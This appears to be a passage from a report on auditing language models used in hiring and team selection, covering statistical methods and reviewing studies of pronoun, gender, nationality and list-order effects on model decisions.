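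Conditional logit assumes that the ratio between two candidates' chances does not depend on who else is in the list. A model that tends to select someone from every country would violate this assumption, because a Nigerian candidate's chances would depend on whether the list held another Nigerian. An auditor can test the assumption by varying the mix of candidates. The simplest way to avoid the problem is to change one candidate per list and compare that candidate's two versions, as in the first example.

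### Repeated runs of the same list

Ten runs of the same list are not ten independent pieces of evidence. Suppose the 1,000 pairs in the first example were 100 profiles run ten times each, and every profile gave the same result in every run. The gap would still be 4 points, but it would rest on 9 profiles selected only as "he/him" and 5 selected only as "they/them". McNemar's statistic would fall from 10.9 to 0.6, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

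Real repeats fall between these extremes, and clustered standard errors adjust for how similar the repeats are. The auditor puts all results from one list, or from one original profile, into a cluster and treats the clusters as the independent units. When Miller did this for a reading test with several questions about each passage, the standard error tripled. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

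Another way to adjust is the cluster bootstrap. Gao and colleagues had four pairs for each job posting, so they drew 6,006 postings at random with replacement, calculated the gap, and repeated this 2,000 times. They used the middle 95% of the results as their confidence interval. The adjustment barely changed their conclusions, but an auditor has to check whether it changes theirs.

Some data need to be clustered in two directions. In *Need or Reputation?*, AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026) made models choose between two researchers from different countries who wanted the same article, data set or CV. They paired each of 32 richer "Global North" countries with each of 80 "Global South" countries. Because each southern country appeared in 32 pairings and each northern one in 80, they clustered by both the northern and the southern country.

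Extra runs do help, up to a point. If *n* is the number of lists and *K* the number of runs of each, the variance of the average result is:

(variance between lists + variance between runs of one list / *K*) / *n*

More runs shrink only the second term. In an example by Miller, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, two runs cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. After a few runs, an auditor gains more from new lists than from further runs.

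Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero as a way to avoid repeats, unless the auditor wants to study the model at that setting. At temperature zero, the model always gives the more likely of two one-word answers. A tag that lowered a candidate's chance of a "yes" from 51% to 49% would therefore change the answer from a certain yes to a certain no, while a tag that lowered it from 95% to 55% would appear to have no effect.

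### Rare pronouns and long lists of tests

A sample of real profiles may include only three people who list "xe/xem". If the model selects all three, and 610 of 1,000 he/him candidates, the odds ratio between the groups is infinite. Some software reports an enormous number instead, without any warning. Statisticians call this problem separation, and Šinkovec, Geroldinger and Heinze (2019), in *Bring More Data!—A Good Advice?*, recommend Firth's correction, which pulls extreme estimates towards the middle. For a table with two rows and two columns, the correction amounts to adding 0.5 to each count. The odds ratio becomes (3.5 / 0.5) / (610.5 / 390.5), or about 4.5. A rough 95% interval runs from 0.2 to 87, which is too wide to show whether the model favours or disfavours xe/xem candidates.

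An auditor could instead collect more people until the estimate is no longer infinite. In simulations by Šinkovec and colleagues, this sometimes required almost twelve times as much data, and Firth's correction made better use of the data in nearly every scenario. The same problem arises when a model almost always makes the same choice. AlDahoul and colleagues used the correction in a second experiment, where GPT-4o favoured a PhD candidate over three other academics in 1,567 of 1,568 decisions. An auditor who builds matched pairs can prevent a shortage of people with "xe/xem" pronouns by putting those pronouns on all 1,000 profiles.

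Making many comparisons causes the opposite problem of finding gaps too easily. An audit with fifteen kinds of role, three pronoun groups and five countries produces 14 relative risk ratios for each of two pronoun groups and four countries, or 84 in all. If pronouns and country had no effect on the model's choices, about four of the 84 would still pass the usual 5% threshold.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.0006. For the fourteen models that Gao and colleagues tested, it gave 0.0036, and two of the apparent race gaps, with p-values of 0.041 and 0.019, were no longer significant. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. The auditor sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than 0.05 times its rank divided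 by *m*, and treats that result and all those before it as significant. With p-values of 0.001, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.20, only the first is significant under Bonferroni, while the first three are under Benjamini–Hochberg. Vohra and Ravikiran named one main test before collecting any data and applied Benjamini–Hochberg to 36 planned comparisons, none of which remained significant.

A stricter threshold also makes real gaps easier to miss, so auditors need further evidence before treating "no significant gap" as no gap. Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial gaps in their ranking data to see whether their analysis would find them. It estimated a planted gap of 0.50 at 0.48, but could not distinguish gaps of 0.05 or 0.10 from zero. They also used an equivalence test, in which the auditor decides beforehand how large a gap would matter and then checks whether the data exclude one that large. They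 chose 0.067 of a place in the ranking. In hiring, the data excluded any penalty for Black-sounding names above 0.052 of a place. In lending and medical triage, the data were too imprecise to exclude a penalty of 0.067.

### Roles studied only among the selected

Comparing roles only among selected candidates can mislead if the model selects the two groups by different standards. The selected people are then no longer comparable, even when the original profiles were identical. In the invented figures below, the model accepts average candidates only if they list "he/him". It then makes half of the strong candidates team leads, whatever their pronouns, and none of the average ones.

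| | He/him | They/them |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 40 strong, 60 average | 40 strong, 60 average |
| Selected | 40 strong, 40 average | 40 strong, 0 average |
| Leads | 20 | 20 |
| Leads as a share of the selected | 25% | 50% |
| Leads as a share of all candidates | 20% | 20% |

Among the selected, they/them candidates appear twice as likely to lead, although the model treats equally strong team members alike. Comparing only selected candidates can also hide bias. If the model assigned only 10 of the strong they/them candidates to lead roles, leads would make up 25% of those selected in both groups, and the comparison would show no gap.

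One remedy is to count "not selected" as another outcome beside the roles, so that every candidate stays in the analysis. This measures the combined effect of selection and role assignment. To isolate role assignment, the auditor can give the model a complete team, change one member's pronouns, and ask only for the roles. A third option is to compare roles among profiles that the model selects in both versions, the 520 in the first example, but the result describes only candidates strong enough to be selected either way.

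### List order and other accidental patterns

Because models favour some list positions, a candidate's position must not be related to their group. If an auditor sorts candidates alphabetically by country, Brazilians will always come before Americans, and a preference for the top of the list will look like a preference for Brazilians. Shuffling every list removes this correlation on average, while a balanced design removes it exactly. Vohra and Ravikiran arranged their lists so that each racial group appeared equally often in each position and at each level of quality. Roles should be shuffled too, since a model may favour whichever role comes first.

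Uneven matching of names to profiles can easily create a gap that looks like bias. When Vohra and Ravikiran tested reworded instructions on a smaller sample, applicants with Black-sounding names seemed to lose 0.32 points on a five-point scale. Their schedule for matching names to applications had given the Black-sounding names weaker applications, with a baseline rating of 2.96 against 3.39. When they compared the same applications, the difference shrank to 0.01. A simple check is to compare the average quality of each group's profiles before looking at any results, and to do this for every subsample.

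### Deciding which roles are worse

A gap in selection clearly disadvantages the group selected less often, because candidates want to be on the team. Whether a gap in roles harms a group depends on what the roles are worth. In the second example, the she/her group does less coding and more documentation and coordination. The group is worse off if coding is the best role, since 40% of its members code instead of 50%, but better off if coordination is the route to management, since 30% coordinate instead of 25%.

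Compared with the he/him group, the she/her group's share is 10 percentage points lower in coding and 5 points higher in each of documentation and coordination. If each role is assigned a value, the she/her group's average is lower only if coding is worth more than the average of the other two roles. For example, if coding paid $60 an hour, coordination $50 and documentation $40, the she/her group would average $51.00 and the he/him group $52.50. If coordination paid $80 instead, the averages would be equal.

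Three roles allow six rankings, and an auditor who has already seen the results can find one under which almost any gap counts as a harm. The auditor should therefore take the ranking from an outside source and write it down before running the model. One possible source is official American wage statistics, which *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) uses to score occupations by average hourly wage. But those statistics describe whole occupations, and a developer who spends the week on documentation may have the same job title and salary as one who writes new code. To rank tasks within an occupation, the auditor could ask developers who will not see the results which tasks they would choose and which lead to promotion.

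If developers disagree about the ranking of roles, the auditor can publish the result under each ranking that has real support. If they agree on one ranking, the auditor can use ordered logistic regression instead of multinomial logistic regression. It estimates how far a signal moves people up or down the whole ranking, which gives one number instead of a ratio for every role, but it assumes that the signal has the same effect on the odds at every step. Without a defensible ranking, the auditor can still report that the model assigns roles differently by pronoun or country, but not which group is worse off as a result.

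## Pronouns and the chance of selection

Gerszberg and colleagues tested the pronouns "he/him", "she/her" and "they/them" on the same résumés. They took five real, anonymised résumés from each of 24 fields, including accounting, teaching and construction, and put 25 gender-neutral names, such as Avery, Casey and Jordan, on each of the 120 résumés. Each name appeared with all three sets of pronouns, which gave 9,000 combinations. They also ran a companion experiment with 25 typically male and 25 typically female names and no pronouns.

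The researchers asked each model to rate every candidate's qualifications from 1 to 10, decide whether to hire them given limited places, and offer an annual salary, with each question in a separate session. The seven models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini 1.0, Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2. The paper came out in 2026, but the models date from 2023 or early 2024, and developers have since replaced them several times.

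Across all models, Gerszberg and colleagues found that women were 14.46% more likely to be selected than men with the same résumé. The difference is relative, so a model that hired 50% of the men would hire about 57% of the women. They do not say whether the figure covers the pronoun experiment, the name experiment or both, so we can't treat it as the effect of writing "she/her". The models also varied a lot. With the ordinary prompt, only three of the seven hired the three pronoun groups at significantly different rates.

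The models showed no consistent pattern in hiring they/them candidates, but generally gave them the highest qualification ratings of the three groups. These ratings differed significantly from those for he/him candidates in six of the seven models, but not from those for she/her candidates in any. Most of the models therefore responded to the tag, though they may have wrongly treated "they" as plural and attributed several people's experience to the candidate.

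Five of the seven models, all except GPT-4 and Gemini, offered women less pay than men on average. Mistral and the smallest Llama also offered they/them candidates less than men, while GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the middle-sized Llama offered them more. The widest gap between women and men in any field was in consulting, where Mistral offered women 89 cents for every dollar it offered men, but across all fields the gap was under 3 cents. The models answered each question in a separate session, so the lower offers cannot explain why they hired more women. An employer who checked only the hiring decisions would have concluded that the models favored women.

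### Prompts meant to reduce the gaps

Gerszberg and colleagues also tried adding two instructions to the prompt, one to give reasons for the answer and the other to uphold the company's values of diversity, equity and inclusion by evaluating everyone fairly. Neither instruction consistently reduced the gaps, and the published test results suggest that they often made the gaps in hiring worse. The table counts the models whose hiring rates differed significantly between groups at the 5% level.

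| Prompt | Pronoun tags (7 models) | Gendered names (6 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3 | 2 |
| Asks for reasons | 4 | 4 |
| Fairness statement | 6 | 5 |
| Both | 6 | 4 |

Chance alone would produce two or three significant results in 52 tests, and 34 were significant. The counts do not show which group gained, but the largest hiring gap that Gerszberg and colleagues describe favoured women. With one of the added prompts, the middle-sized Llama was up to three times as likely to hire women as men.

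Some of this increase may come from the models becoming more selective. In the pronoun experiment, asking for reasons cut the hiring rate by 26%. A model that accepts everyone cannot show a gap between groups, and the smallest Llama may have been close to this with the ordinary prompt. Its p-value was 1.0, so it hired all three groups at practically the same rate. When the prompt asked for reasons, the same model showed a very clear gap, which the new prompt may have exposed rather than created.

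The bias score in the paper is less useful than these counts. Gerszberg and colleagues subtract the p-value for each pair of groups from 1 and average the results, so a higher score should mean more bias. But the same small gap would score higher in a larger experiment, because its p-value shrinks as the sample grows. A perfectly fair model would score about 0.5 rather than zero, because its p-values would be spread evenly between 0 and 1. For such a model, any change of prompt would appear to reduce bias about half the time.

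Gaebler and colleagues had no more success with a similar instruction. They told GPT-3.5 to follow the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces American employment discrimination law, but the model still rated women moderately higher than men.

### How employers respond to "they/them"

The best human comparison is Eames's 2023 field experiment, which found that listing "they/them" instead of no pronouns lowered the rate of positive responses from employers by about 5.5 percentage points. Eames sent 3,985 pairs of résumés to employers in six American cities, for 15 occupations that require no more than a high-school education, such as cashier, janitor and truck driver. The résumés in each pair had the same level of education and amount of relevant experience. A response counted as positive if the employer offered an interview or asked the applicant to get in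 touch.

The cities came in pairs from the same state, so both cities in a pair had the same state law and state economy. In each pair, one city leaned Democratic in the 2020 presidential election and the other leaned Republican (Seattle and Spokane, for example).

| Share of positive responses | No pronouns | He/him or she/her | They/them |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cities | 31.3% | 29.4% | 25.8% |
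| Democratic-leaning | 32.1% | 31.1% | 28.3% |
| Republican-leaning | 30.5% | 27.5% | 23.3% |

The impact ratio for "they/them" against no pronouns is 0.82 overall, just above the four-fifths threshold. It is 0.88 in the Democratic-leaning cities and 0.76 in the Republican-leaning ones. The difference between the two kinds of city was significant in four of the five versions of the analysis, but with only six cities it could reflect something other than politics.

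Eames tested whether other conditions changed the penalty and found that they mostly did not. The penalty did not shrink as relevant experience increased, as it should have if employers were treating "they/them" as a sign of lower ability. It was also not clearly smaller when the advertisement described the employer as "equal opportunity". By comparison, women applying for male-dominated jobs in the same experiment faced a penalty of 5.6 to 6.4 points.

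Kline and colleagues had estimated a much smaller effect, about one point, in their experiment with very large companies, and "he/him" and "she/her" lowered responses by about as much. Eames's result is better evidence of a penalty specific to "they/them", because Eames designed the experiment specifically to test pronouns on résumés and found a significant difference between "they/them" and the other two sets. The result may understate the penalty, because some employers probably never opened the résumé and so never saw the pronouns, and because all three states ban employment discrimination based on gender identity. But Eames warns that the results probably do not apply to higher-skill jobs, so they are at best a rough guide to how a human manager would staff a software team.

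Employers in Eames's experiment penalised they/them candidates on average, while the models in the Gerszberg experiment did not all lean the same way. This difference is weak evidence that the models are fairer, because any single model may still disfavour they/them candidates.

### Choosing between candidates and scoring them one at a time

Gaebler and colleagues created eight versions of each of 801 applicants' teaching applications, 6,408 in all, and had the models score each version separately. The published study covered eleven models, up from eight in the study's first version. In *Supplemental Material for "Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities"*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues convert the scores into hiring decisions by assuming that a school district hires everyone who scores at or above a given cut-off. Hiring rates differed between groups by a few percentage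 points, with the largest differences at the highest cut-offs, where the fewest applicants pass.

Those gaps cannot be attributed to pronouns, because names and titles changed with them. The experiment also left out nonbinary applicants. Gaebler and colleagues explain that a first name alone rarely signals a nonbinary identity, and that too few applicants referred to themselves in the third person for changed pronouns to signal it.

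Rozado's name-swapping test, described earlier, had models choose between a man's and a woman's CV for jobs in 70 occupations, with ten job descriptions for each. The models chose the woman in 56.9% of 30,690 valid decisions. The preference was statistically significant in all 22 models and in every occupation except carpenter. It was stronger in occupations where women make up more of the real workforce, which suggests that the choices partly reflect job stereotypes as well as a general preference for women.

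Further tests tied the result to gender. Adding the line "Gender: Male" or "Gender: Female" raised the women's share to 58.9%. When Rozado replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B" and alternated which label stood for which sex, the models chose men and women equally often. Stating "he/him" or "she/her" gave candidates of either sex a small advantage, which was significant in 17 of the 22 models.

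Rozado then had the models score the same CVs from 1 to 10, one at a time, and the preference for women almost disappeared. Women scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on average, and the difference was not significant in any single model. If scores followed a bell curve, a gap that small would put the woman ahead in about 52.5% of random pairs. When the models were forced to choose between two candidates, they picked the woman 56.9% of the time, which is almost three times as far from an even split.

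Scores from 1 to 10 are coarse, so two good CVs may both get an 8, and a weak preference may appear only when the model has to choose between them. Rozado's CVs were closely matched because language models wrote them all from similar instructions, so there were probably many near-ties.

Vohra and Ravikiran found no such contrast in five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. They compared the scores the models gave job applications one at a time with the models' rankings of four applications. Women did better by 0.03 standard deviations when scored than when ranked, with a 95% interval from −0.14 to 0.20, so a modest effect in either direction remains possible.

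The two studies can both be right because their tasks differed. Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties, and the four applications in their main ranking test differed in quality, which was a legitimate reason to rank one above another. When the four applications were identical apart from the names, the models ranked them equally every time. Rozado did not allow ties. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that their result does not cover forced rankings, and that forcing an order may have produced part of the contrast that an earlier study of charitable aid reported.

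The evidence indicates that a forced choice between close candidates can reveal a preference that is barely visible in their scores, but not that comparison always reveals bias that scoring hides. A model faces such a choice when it fills the last place on a team. Newer models may have weaker preferences, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to tell whether the age of the models or the design of the task explains the difference in results.

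### The advantage of being listed first

The order of the CVs affected Rozado's results more than gender did. Models chose the first candidate in the prompt 63.5% of the time, and 21 of the 22 models significantly favoured that position. The exception, a reasoning version of Gemini 2.0, favoured the second.

Because each sex came first in half of the prompts, the two averages are enough to work out how order and gender combined. Let *p* be the woman's chance of winning when she is first and *q* her chance when she is second. The man wins from first place with a chance of 1 − *q*, so:

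(*p* + *q*) / 2 = 0.569

(*p* + 1 − *q*) / 2 = 0.635

The solution is *p* = 0.704 and *q* = 0.434. A woman was selected about 70% of the time when listed first and 43% when listed second, while a man was selected about 57% of the time when listed first and 30% when listed second. An auditor who always listed the man first would therefore have reported that the models favoured men. Rozado removed the effect of order from the average by swapping the names, but order still affects the result when an employer runs a single list once.

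In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings, being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 of a place out of four. That was about twice the largest gap between any demographic groups on the same task, though the data were too noisy to establish that order mattered more than demographic group. Employers can address this fairly easily by running each list several times in shuffled order.

### Why results for women do not carry over

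A model that favours women does not necessarily favour they/them candidates, though there is some evidence that preferences for different groups occur together. In Gao and colleagues' audit, models that favoured Black-sounding names also tended to favour women's names. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, suspect that the cause is post-training, the later stage of training in which developers adjust how a model behaves, partly to correct biases. Gerszberg and colleagues similarly suggest that the models may overcompensate when a question looks like a test of bias.

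If that explanation is right, the corrections should benefit the groups that developers had in mind when they made them. It is unclear whether those groups included people who use "they/them", and the hiring results give little sign that they did. In the Gerszberg experiment, the same models read the same résumés under the same names, and their preference for women did not extend to they/them candidates. When Parziale and colleagues had models select software teams, the models heavily penalized they/them candidates.

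Human employers also treat the two groups differently. In the 2025 follow-up, Eames found that employers penalised female names in male-dominated occupations and male names in female-dominated ones. The same pattern held for the first names of applicants who listed "they/them", and those who were also of the minority sex in the occupation did worse still. Sex and nonbinary identity thus had separate effects, so an audit that measures only the effect of sex would miss any effect of nonbinary identity.

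Another difficulty is that "he" and "she" appear far more often in models' training text than singular "they" or neopronouns such as "xe/xem". *Do They Understand Them?* (2025) describes an earlier benchmark, MISGENDERED, which told models a person's pronouns and tested whether they then used the right ones. Models sometimes replaced "they" with "he" or "she". With neopronouns, accuracy fell below 10% when the prompt contained no worked examples. One likely reason is that the software that divides text into pieces for a model often splits unfamiliar pronouns into fragments that carry little meaning.

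Those scores come from older models, and current ones may do much better. None of the hiring experiments described here put neopronouns on a résumé, so they don't show whether listing "xe/xem" helps or hurts a candidate's chance of selection.

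## Country of origin in team selection

Nakano and colleagues ran the first test in which a language model filled a whole software team, varying the candidates' country but not their pronouns. They gave GPT-4 real GitHub profiles from the United States, India, Nigeria and Poland and asked it to pick a team and give each member a role. Parziale and colleagues later used a similar task with five countries and varied pronouns as well.

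The profiles came from accounts created in January of each year from 2019 to 2023. The researchers dropped profiles whose biographies named a place, were not in English, or were unusually short or long, then drew 100 per country from the remaining 3,657. The model received only the username, biography and location.

In each of 100 runs, GPT-4 received eight profiles in random order, two from each country, and had to choose six. The prompt told it to act as a recruiter but described no project and listed no roles, so GPT-4 had no stated requirements to judge the profiles against.

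| Country | Both selected | One selected | Neither selected | Share of candidates selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 37% | 55% | 8% | 64.5% |
| India | 50% | 49% | 1% | 74.5% |
| Nigeria | 63% | 35% | 2% | 80.5% |
| Poland | 64% | 34% | 2% | 81% |
| Random choice | 54% | 43% | 4% | 75% |

Random choice would keep both candidates from a given country in 54% of runs, because 15 of the 28 ways to drop two people from eight keep that pair. GPT-4 kept both Nigerians, or both Poles, in nearly two thirds of runs, but both Americans in just over a third. The impact ratio between American and Polish candidates is just under 0.80, which the four-fifths rule would flag. GPT-4 does not seem to have selected for a mix of countries, since it dropped two people from the same country in 13 runs and random choice would do so in about 14.

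The differences between the United States and Nigeria, and between the United States and Poland, were statistically significant. But the test treated the four countries as independent, although an extra place for one country always means one fewer for another. Each country also had 200 places in the lists but only 100 profiles to fill them, so some profiles must have appeared more than once. The p-values are therefore only approximate. Even so, 37 runs against an expected 54 is a large shortfall.

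### Job titles by country

GPT-4 made up its own job titles. The table shows how it divided each title among the four countries.

| Job title | United States | India | Nigeria | Poland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontend developer | 13% | 18% | 45% | 24% |
| Full stack developer | 15% | 22% | 33% | 30% |
| Web developer | 6% | 32% | 42% | 19% |
| Backend developer | 10% | 33% | 30% | 27% |
| Data analyst | 11% | 22% | 44% | 22% |
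| Software developer | 24% | 36% | 28% | 12% |
| Data scientist | 42% | 38% | 8% | 12% |
| Software engineer | 17% | 25% | 42% | 17% |
| Junior developer | 6% | 18% | 0% | 76% |

Americans made up about 21% of the people selected, Indians 25%, and Nigerians and Poles 27% each. If titles were unrelated to country, each title would be split in roughly those proportions. Instead, Americans got twice their share of the "data scientist" titles, and Poles got almost three times their share of the "junior developer" titles.

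Nakano and colleagues published only percentages, for titles that the model used at least ten times, and some of the counts may be very small. The percentages for "software engineer" are consistent with a total of 12 people, divided two, three, five and two. If that was the total, five or more Nigerians would occur by chance about one time in five. The percentages for "junior developer" are consistent with a total of 17 people, 13 of them Polish, which is much harder to explain by chance.

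The paper also says that most Nigerian developers became software engineers, but the table cannot show this because it gives the percentage of engineers who were Nigerian, not the percentage of Nigerians who became engineers. If there were only 12 engineers, five of the roughly 160 Nigerians selected got that title. "Software engineer" and "software developer" are close to synonyms anyway, and Nigerians got 42% of the engineer roles and 28% of the developer roles.

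None of this isolates the effect of country, because details in the biographies could also explain the titles. A degree in statistics, for example, is a good reason to call someone a data scientist. The researchers acknowledge that they would still have to check the titles against the profiles. They published no role results for profiles with changed locations, so the Polish people given junior roles may simply have been students.

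### Swapping the locations

For selection, Nakano and colleagues did change the locations. Four country labels can be assigned to four groups of profiles in 24 ways, including the original. They ran the other 23 as well, 100 times each. The table gives the share of runs in which GPT-4 selected both candidates from a group, with the original results in bold.

| Profiles written by users in | Labelled United States | Labelled India | Labelled Nigeria | Labelled Poland |
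|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | **37%** | 31% | 31% | 30% |
| India | 56% | **50%** | 47% | 51% |
| Nigeria | 74% | 67% | **63%** | 66% |
| Poland | 70% | 63% | 59% | **64%** |

Every group did best when labeled American. Nigerian profiles rose from 63% to 74% with that label, and American profiles fell from 37% to about 31% without it. American profiles still did worst under every label.

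The gap between real Americans and real Nigerians therefore has two parts that pull in opposite directions. Splitting it in the same way as the earlier gap between two developers gives:

37 − 63 = (37 − 31) + (31 − 63) = 6 − 32 = −26 points

The first bracket compares American profiles under the American and Nigerian labels, and they gain 6 points from the American label. The second compares American and Nigerian profiles that all carry the Nigerian label, and the American profiles trail by 32 points. Averaged over the whole table, changing the label shifts the result by about 9 points, while changing the profiles shifts it by about 35.

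GPT-4 would have appeared to disfavour Americans in an audit that compared only real profiles, but to favour them in one that looked only at the labels.

The reason the American profiles were less attractive is unknown. The researchers suggest that writing style may differ by region, but they did not publish the biographies, to protect the users' privacy. They left the usernames in place, and these often contain real names, so "Nigerian text" in this experiment can include a recognisably Nigerian name.

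The swaps also isolate the effect of a label less well than a matched pair would, because each one changed the labels of at least four of the eight candidates. Every list had two people labelled American, so the Nigerian profiles could gain that label only if the American profiles lost it. This happened in six of the 24 arrangements. One exchanged only the American and Nigerian labels, and the other five moved the Indian or Polish labels too. The rise from 63% to 74% therefore combines a gain for the Nigerians with a loss for their rivals. A single Nigerian developer who changed only their own location would probably gain less.

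Some of the differences may be chance. All the significant differences that Nakano and colleagues list are between the American label and another label on the same profiles, such as 70% for Polish profiles labelled American and 59% for those labelled Nigerian. They found no significant differences among the results for American profiles. The 37% comes from only 100 runs and has a margin of error of about 9 points, so the fall to 31% could be noise.

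There is reasonably good evidence that the American label gave an advantage with this one model, a June 2023 version of GPT-4 that OpenAI has since replaced. All 2,400 runs cost $6.20, so it would be cheap to repeat the experiment on current models, changing one label at a time.

### British and Indian interviews

In *Invisible Filters*, Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues (2025) studied the influence of a candidate's own words. They filmed 100 job seekers in Britain and Ireland and 100 in India, each answering five general interview questions. Software transcribed the answers, and the researchers replaced names, cities and organisations with placeholders such as "City Y". GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash then rated the transcripts from 1 to 5 on hireability, overall impression, self-promotion and storytelling. Technical faults left 95 transcripts from Britain and Ireland and 99 from India.

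Median scores ranged from 2.75 to 3.25 for the British group and from 2 to 2.75 for the Indian group. Both models rated the Indian transcripts significantly lower on everything except self-promotion, on which only GPT-4o rated them significantly lower.

The researchers next used regression to adjust for vocabulary variety, sentence length, readability, and the use of hedging words ("maybe") and assertive words ("certainly"). The British transcripts still scored 0.44 points higher on hireability and 0.83 points higher on storytelling. But these five measures describe only how a person speaks. Interviewers also care about content, such as whether an answer described a real achievement or addressed the question.

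There were good reasons for the content to differ. The Indian participants were all students aged 18 to 23 at the researchers' own university, while half of the British group were 30 or older and could draw on more work experience. Everyone in the British group spoke English as a first language. Speech-recognition software also tends to make more mistakes with non-Western accents, although most of the errors found in a manual check of 30% of the transcripts involved names. Human recruiters did not rate the same transcripts, so nobody knows whether they would have found a gap of the same size.

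In a second test, Rao and colleagues put eight kinds of Indian name on each of 50 Indian transcripts, varying gender, caste and region (north or south). Caste and region had no significant effect on GPT-4o's scores. Gender had small effects on two of the four scores, but these effects disappeared in follow-up comparisons.

The test used only Indian names and never put a British name on an Indian transcript, so it doesn't show how GPT-4o responds to a foreign name. The result is therefore not evidence that wording matters and names don't, though it can be misread that way.

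### Language style and nationality

A model that gives Indian transcripts lower scores when nationality is not stated may be responding to weaker answers, a style of English, or a nationality inferred from that style. An auditor needs the same answers in two styles to separate the effect of content from that of style.

*Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (Orita, Ogawa and Kawahara, 2026) used emails in which learners of Japanese asked for a reference or a deadline extension, or turned down a request. Native speakers had rewritten the emails, keeping the same content. Six models rated 145 pairs of emails, and 1,536 Japanese people each rated one email. Neither the models nor the people received any information about the writers.

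All six models rated the learners as less fluent, which is reasonable, but also as less competent and less warm. On a five-point scale, GPT-5.4 rated the learners 0.95 points lower on fluency and 0.62 lower on "status", an average of ratings for intelligence, competence and education. The gaps in human ratings were 1.11 and 0.57. The rewriting may have changed the politeness as well as the grammar, but a request for a deadline extension is weak evidence of intelligence in either version.

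People rated learners much the same whatever their first language, but the models' ratings differed significantly between speakers of English, Chinese, French, Korean and Spanish on nearly every measure. A model can therefore treat nationalities differently even when the prompt mentions no country.

Whether marking candidates down for non-native phrasing is nationality bias depends on the job. If a role involves writing to customers in Japanese, fluency is a qualification, and a lower score for weaker Japanese is not bias even though it mostly affects foreigners. A backend developer only needs to be understood. If a model ranks that developer below an equally skilled native speaker for phrasing alone, foreigners lose places over something the job does not require. The effect is nationality bias, even if the model never identified a nationality.

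Bias is harder to identify when nobody has measured the skill separately. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) found that a model's scores for English-test essays differed consistently between first-language groups, but could not establish whether the differences reflected proficiency or bias. The British and Indian interviews have the same problem. Having recruiters rate the transcripts for content alone could help, as could having an editor reword a set of the Indian answers without adding anything.

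### Foreign names and credentials before human employers

*Why Do Skilled Immigrants Struggle in the Labor Market?* provides the best human benchmark. Oreopoulos (2011) sent about 13,000 invented résumés to employers in Toronto and Montreal, for jobs that mostly required a degree and several years of experience. Most employers received four résumés. One had an English name with Canadian education and experience, another changed only the name to a foreign one, a third also had a foreign degree, and a fourth added foreign experience. This design separates the effects of a foreign name, foreign education and foreign experience.

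Oreopoulos (2009) reported results for the first 6,000 résumés in a working paper of the same title. Of the applicants with English names, 16% received an interview request, compared with 11% of those with Chinese, Indian or Pakistani names and the same Canadian background, an impact ratio of about 0.69. Foreign experience lowered the rate further. The country where applicants earned their degree made no difference among those with four to six years of Canadian experience.

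Recruiters told Oreopoulos that they worried about language skills. But the callback gap was just as large for applicants who listed fluency in several languages or experience at a multinational firm. Such evidence should have narrowed the gap if language skills had been the real reason for it. *Do large employers treat racial minorities more fairly?* reanalysed the data and found that Asian names cut the chance of a callback by 20% at organisations with more than 500 employees and by nearly 40% at smaller ones.

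GPT-4 also selected candidates more often when they were labelled American, but the effect looks much weaker than this human preference. When Nakano and colleagues relabelled Indian profiles as American, the share of candidates selected rose only from 74.5% to 77.5%. The comparison is rough because GPT-4 had to accept three candidates in four, whereas the Canadian employers rejected most applicants. The employers were also judging Canadians with Indian names rather than developers in India.

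### Audits from 2025 and 2026

Few newer audits vary country directly. *Small Changes, Large Consequences (2025)* examined how models rank and summarise applicants, but covered only gender and race and left nationality to future work. Other audits use a university, a name or a place of residence to signal country.

Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache (2026), in *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models*, tried to separate a university's country from its prestige. Four small models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, scored otherwise identical candidates from 0 to 10 for jobs, loans, grants and similar decisions.

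| Average score | United States | Latin America |
|---|---|---|
| High prestige | MIT: 7.76 | UNAM, Mexico: 7.53 |
| Low prestige | Framingham State: 7.47 | Guayaquil, Ecuador: 7.45 |

The paper reports a significant country effect of 0.13 points in favour of American universities overall, and 0.19 points in hiring. Almost all of the overall effect comes from the high-prestige pair, MIT and UNAM; the two low-prestige universities differ by only 0.02 points. MIT is far more prestigious than UNAM, so the effect may reflect a preference for MIT rather than for American degrees. With one university in each cell, the experiment can't separate the effect of country from that of the particular university. A separate test found no significant difference between English, Latino and Arabic names.

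A much larger experiment also found that names made little difference on average. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026), Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues at Malt, a European freelance marketplace, had Gemini 2.0 Flash score 172,800 combinations of invented developers and projects, in French. Arabic men's names changed the ten-point score by an average of 0.001 compared with European ones. Small effects in opposite directions cancelled out. An Arabic name lowered a perfectly matched candidate's score by 0.026 points, but reduced the penalty for too little experience by 0.071. Both effects are trivial compared with that penalty, which was 2.25 points.

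Two results from the Malt study matter more for team selection. Profiles with Arabic names scored slightly lower when the work was remote, as it often is for developers abroad. Demographic signals also had more influence when the model ranked candidates side by side, as gender did in Rozado's forced choices. However, the ranking test was preliminary, and an Arabic name in France suggests ancestry at least as much as nationality.

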